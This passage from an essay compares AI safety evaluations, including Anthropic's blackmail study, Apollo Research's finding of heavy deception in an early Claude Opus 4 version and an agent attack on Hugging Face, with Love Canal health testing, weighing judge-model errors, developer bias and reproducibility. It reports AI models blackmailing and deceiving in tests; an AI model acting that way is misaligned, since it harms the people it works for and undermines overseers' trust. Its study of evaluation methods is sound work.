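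Both AI studies resemble Picciano's in relying on one scorer. Picciano read all the slides himself. In Anthropic's blackmail study, one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified the transcripts with some help from simple text matching, and in the 2026 follow-up GPT-5.5 did so alone. If a judge model makes the same mistake every time, more runs will not reveal it, and Lynch and colleagues noted that their confidence intervals did not allow for such errors. However, a written threat is much easier to recognise than a faint fragment of chromosome. Lynch and colleagues also put their transcripts online, so anyone can score them again, whereas Shaw could check Picciano's work only because he chose to give her his photographs.

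The EPA was preparing a lawsuit and had a reason to find damage, while a developer testing its own product usually has a commercial reason to find little danger. An alarming result from a developer is therefore more credible in this respect than a reassuring one, although a company like Anthropic may also benefit from a reputation for taking danger seriously. The more likely bias is that developers will leave bad results unpublished, which outside readers cannot detect from the published results.

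AI tests are also far easier to repeat. The CDC needed almost two years to begin its retest at Love Canal, while Anthropic published a controlled version of its blackmail test, with the code, within about a month. Quick correction makes early release less risky. There is also less excuse for omitting a control, since running another version of a prompt costs much less than the $10,000 the EPA saved by omitting one.

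But repeating a test requires the same model, and developers keep changing theirs. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, an outside group, Apollo Research, tested an early version and found so much deception that it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic thought the deception was largely due to the version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, and worked on fixing this. It released the final model without results from the same tests, but its own similar tests led it to believe that the final model's behaviour was roughly in line with that of other models.

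A review that takes a year may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses, which is a reason to publish early. But if the company keeps a copy of the model, reviewers can test exactly the same version years later, whereas a person's blood cells may heal in that time.

The largest difference from Love Canal is that AI test results are rarely about a person's own body. People who read about the blackmail test did not have to wonder, as Phyllis Whitenight did, what they had passed on to their children. A false alarm about a model can still lead to bad laws or wasted money, but it is less cruel than a false alarm about a person's health. The case for immediate release is also weaker, because the Love Canal residents' best claim to the results was that they came from their own blood. Hugging Face had a similar claim in July 2026, because the attack was on its own systems and it needed to know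 at once what the agents had done there.
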